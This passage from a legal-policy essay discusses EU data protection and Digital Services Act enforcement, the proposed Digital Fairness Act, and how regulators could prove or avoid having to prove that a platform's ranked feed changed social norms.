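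Gentile replies that these complaints repeat older attacks on human rights, and that people should not dismiss a right because of selected failures. Few would abolish the right to vote because some citizens don't use it. She sees three strengths in a right to data protection. It protects people against powerful companies, it applies widely enough to cover data that crosses borders, and its procedures let authorities, companies and, to a lesser extent, individuals keep revising what the law requires through dialogue.

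Gentile's comparison with human rights explains some of the hostility, but it does not answer the objection about enforcement, which can involve a five-year wait. Her argument about dialogue is stronger. The Belgian authority would have closed the VRT case without the Austrian objection, and Meta's users have a third option on advertising today because complainants, courts and regulators kept rejecting the company's earlier answers. Gentile admits that such a dialogue may favour the side with better lawyers. The dialogue must also start from a right, and people have no right to have other people's expectations stay the same.

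### Enforcement by the Commission

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission itself supervises the largest platforms, which pay a yearly fee towards the cost and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Central supervision avoids the GDPR's dependence on a few national authorities, above all Ireland's.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for the misleading blue checkmark and for breaches of the rules on advertising records and researchers' access to data. Its case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, took only 105 days. TikTok had launched the app in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to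 bring them back in the EU legally binding, without having to show that any user had become addicted.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give the Commission similar powers over consumer law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the old directive with a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with turnover of €10 billion worldwide and €300 million in those countries, the maximum fine would be €600 million in a Commission case and could be as low as €12 million in a coordinated national case.

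Central enforcement has drawbacks. The Commission chooses its cases, so individuals cannot insist on a decision as they can under the GDPR. It is also a political body that negotiates trade agreements and proposes laws, whereas the Charter requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. This exposes it to political pressure, which is a greater danger in cases about norms than in cases about checkmarks.

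### Proving that a norm has changed

A data protection authority can usually establish a breach from the processing itself. In *Planet49*, for example, the judges did not ask whether the pre-ticked box had harmed anybody. Showing that an AI system changed a social norm takes much more evidence.

Suppose that residents of a town claim the ranked feed has made insults normal. They need a *baseline*, meaning what people believed before the feed arrived, which nobody can measure afterwards. Suppose a survey was done at the time, and the share of residents who think most of their neighbours approve of insults has since risen from 30% to 45%. The residents must also show that the feed *caused* the rise. If the share rose from 30% to 40% in a similar town without the feed, the feed may account for 5 of the 15 points. With 400 respondents in each of the four surveys, the margin of error on those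 5 points is about 9 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The residents would need about 1,500 people per survey to rule that out, and the platform would still reply that no two towns are alike. Finally, they must define the *affected group*, which includes people who have never opened the app.

Few authorities could win such a case, and fewer could do it in 15 months. But the law often forbids conduct without requiring proof of harm each time; for example, the police do not have to show that a speeding driver would have hit someone.

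The feed's design could itself be the breach. To enforce the daily cap of one post per author, an inspector could open test accounts, scroll through the first hundred posts and look for repeated names. The Dutch case on Meta's feeds was quick because the judges only had to establish that the apps kept returning users to the profiled version. Similarly, a breach of the digital fairness chapter in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would automatically be unfair, so an authority would not have to show that the breach had distorted any consumer's decision.

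Rules like this can restrict useful posting and still fail to stop abuse. A weather service that posts hourly storm warnings would break the cap, so legislators would need exceptions. Ten hostile users could also open ten accounts each. The inspector would then find no repeated names, even though the distortion had returned.

The breach could also be a missing assessment, as in the TikTok Lite case. The law could require a platform to run a survey and comparison like the one sketched for the companion chatbot before it introduced a new ranking. An authority would then ask for the file. If the platform had no file, or the file lacked a baseline or a comparison group, the platform would have broken the law whether or not the ranking did any damage. This makes the company responsible for measurement, and the company can survey users before the ranking changes. The survey would also expose the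 trick with the extra accounts, because it would show users' beliefs drifting away from the facts again. But companies might fill in the form and change nothing, as critics say they do with their present risk reports.

Harm would still matter when the authority chose a penalty. Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to consider the gravity of a breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. Without evidence about the norm, an authority could easily justify an order to produce the assessment, but it would struggle to justify a fine of 6% of turnover.

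The residents would get no compensation under a rule like Article 82 because they could not prove damage or causation. They would depend on an authority, or on a non-profit body that could sue, as the German consumer association did, without having to identify a resident whom the feed had made ruder.
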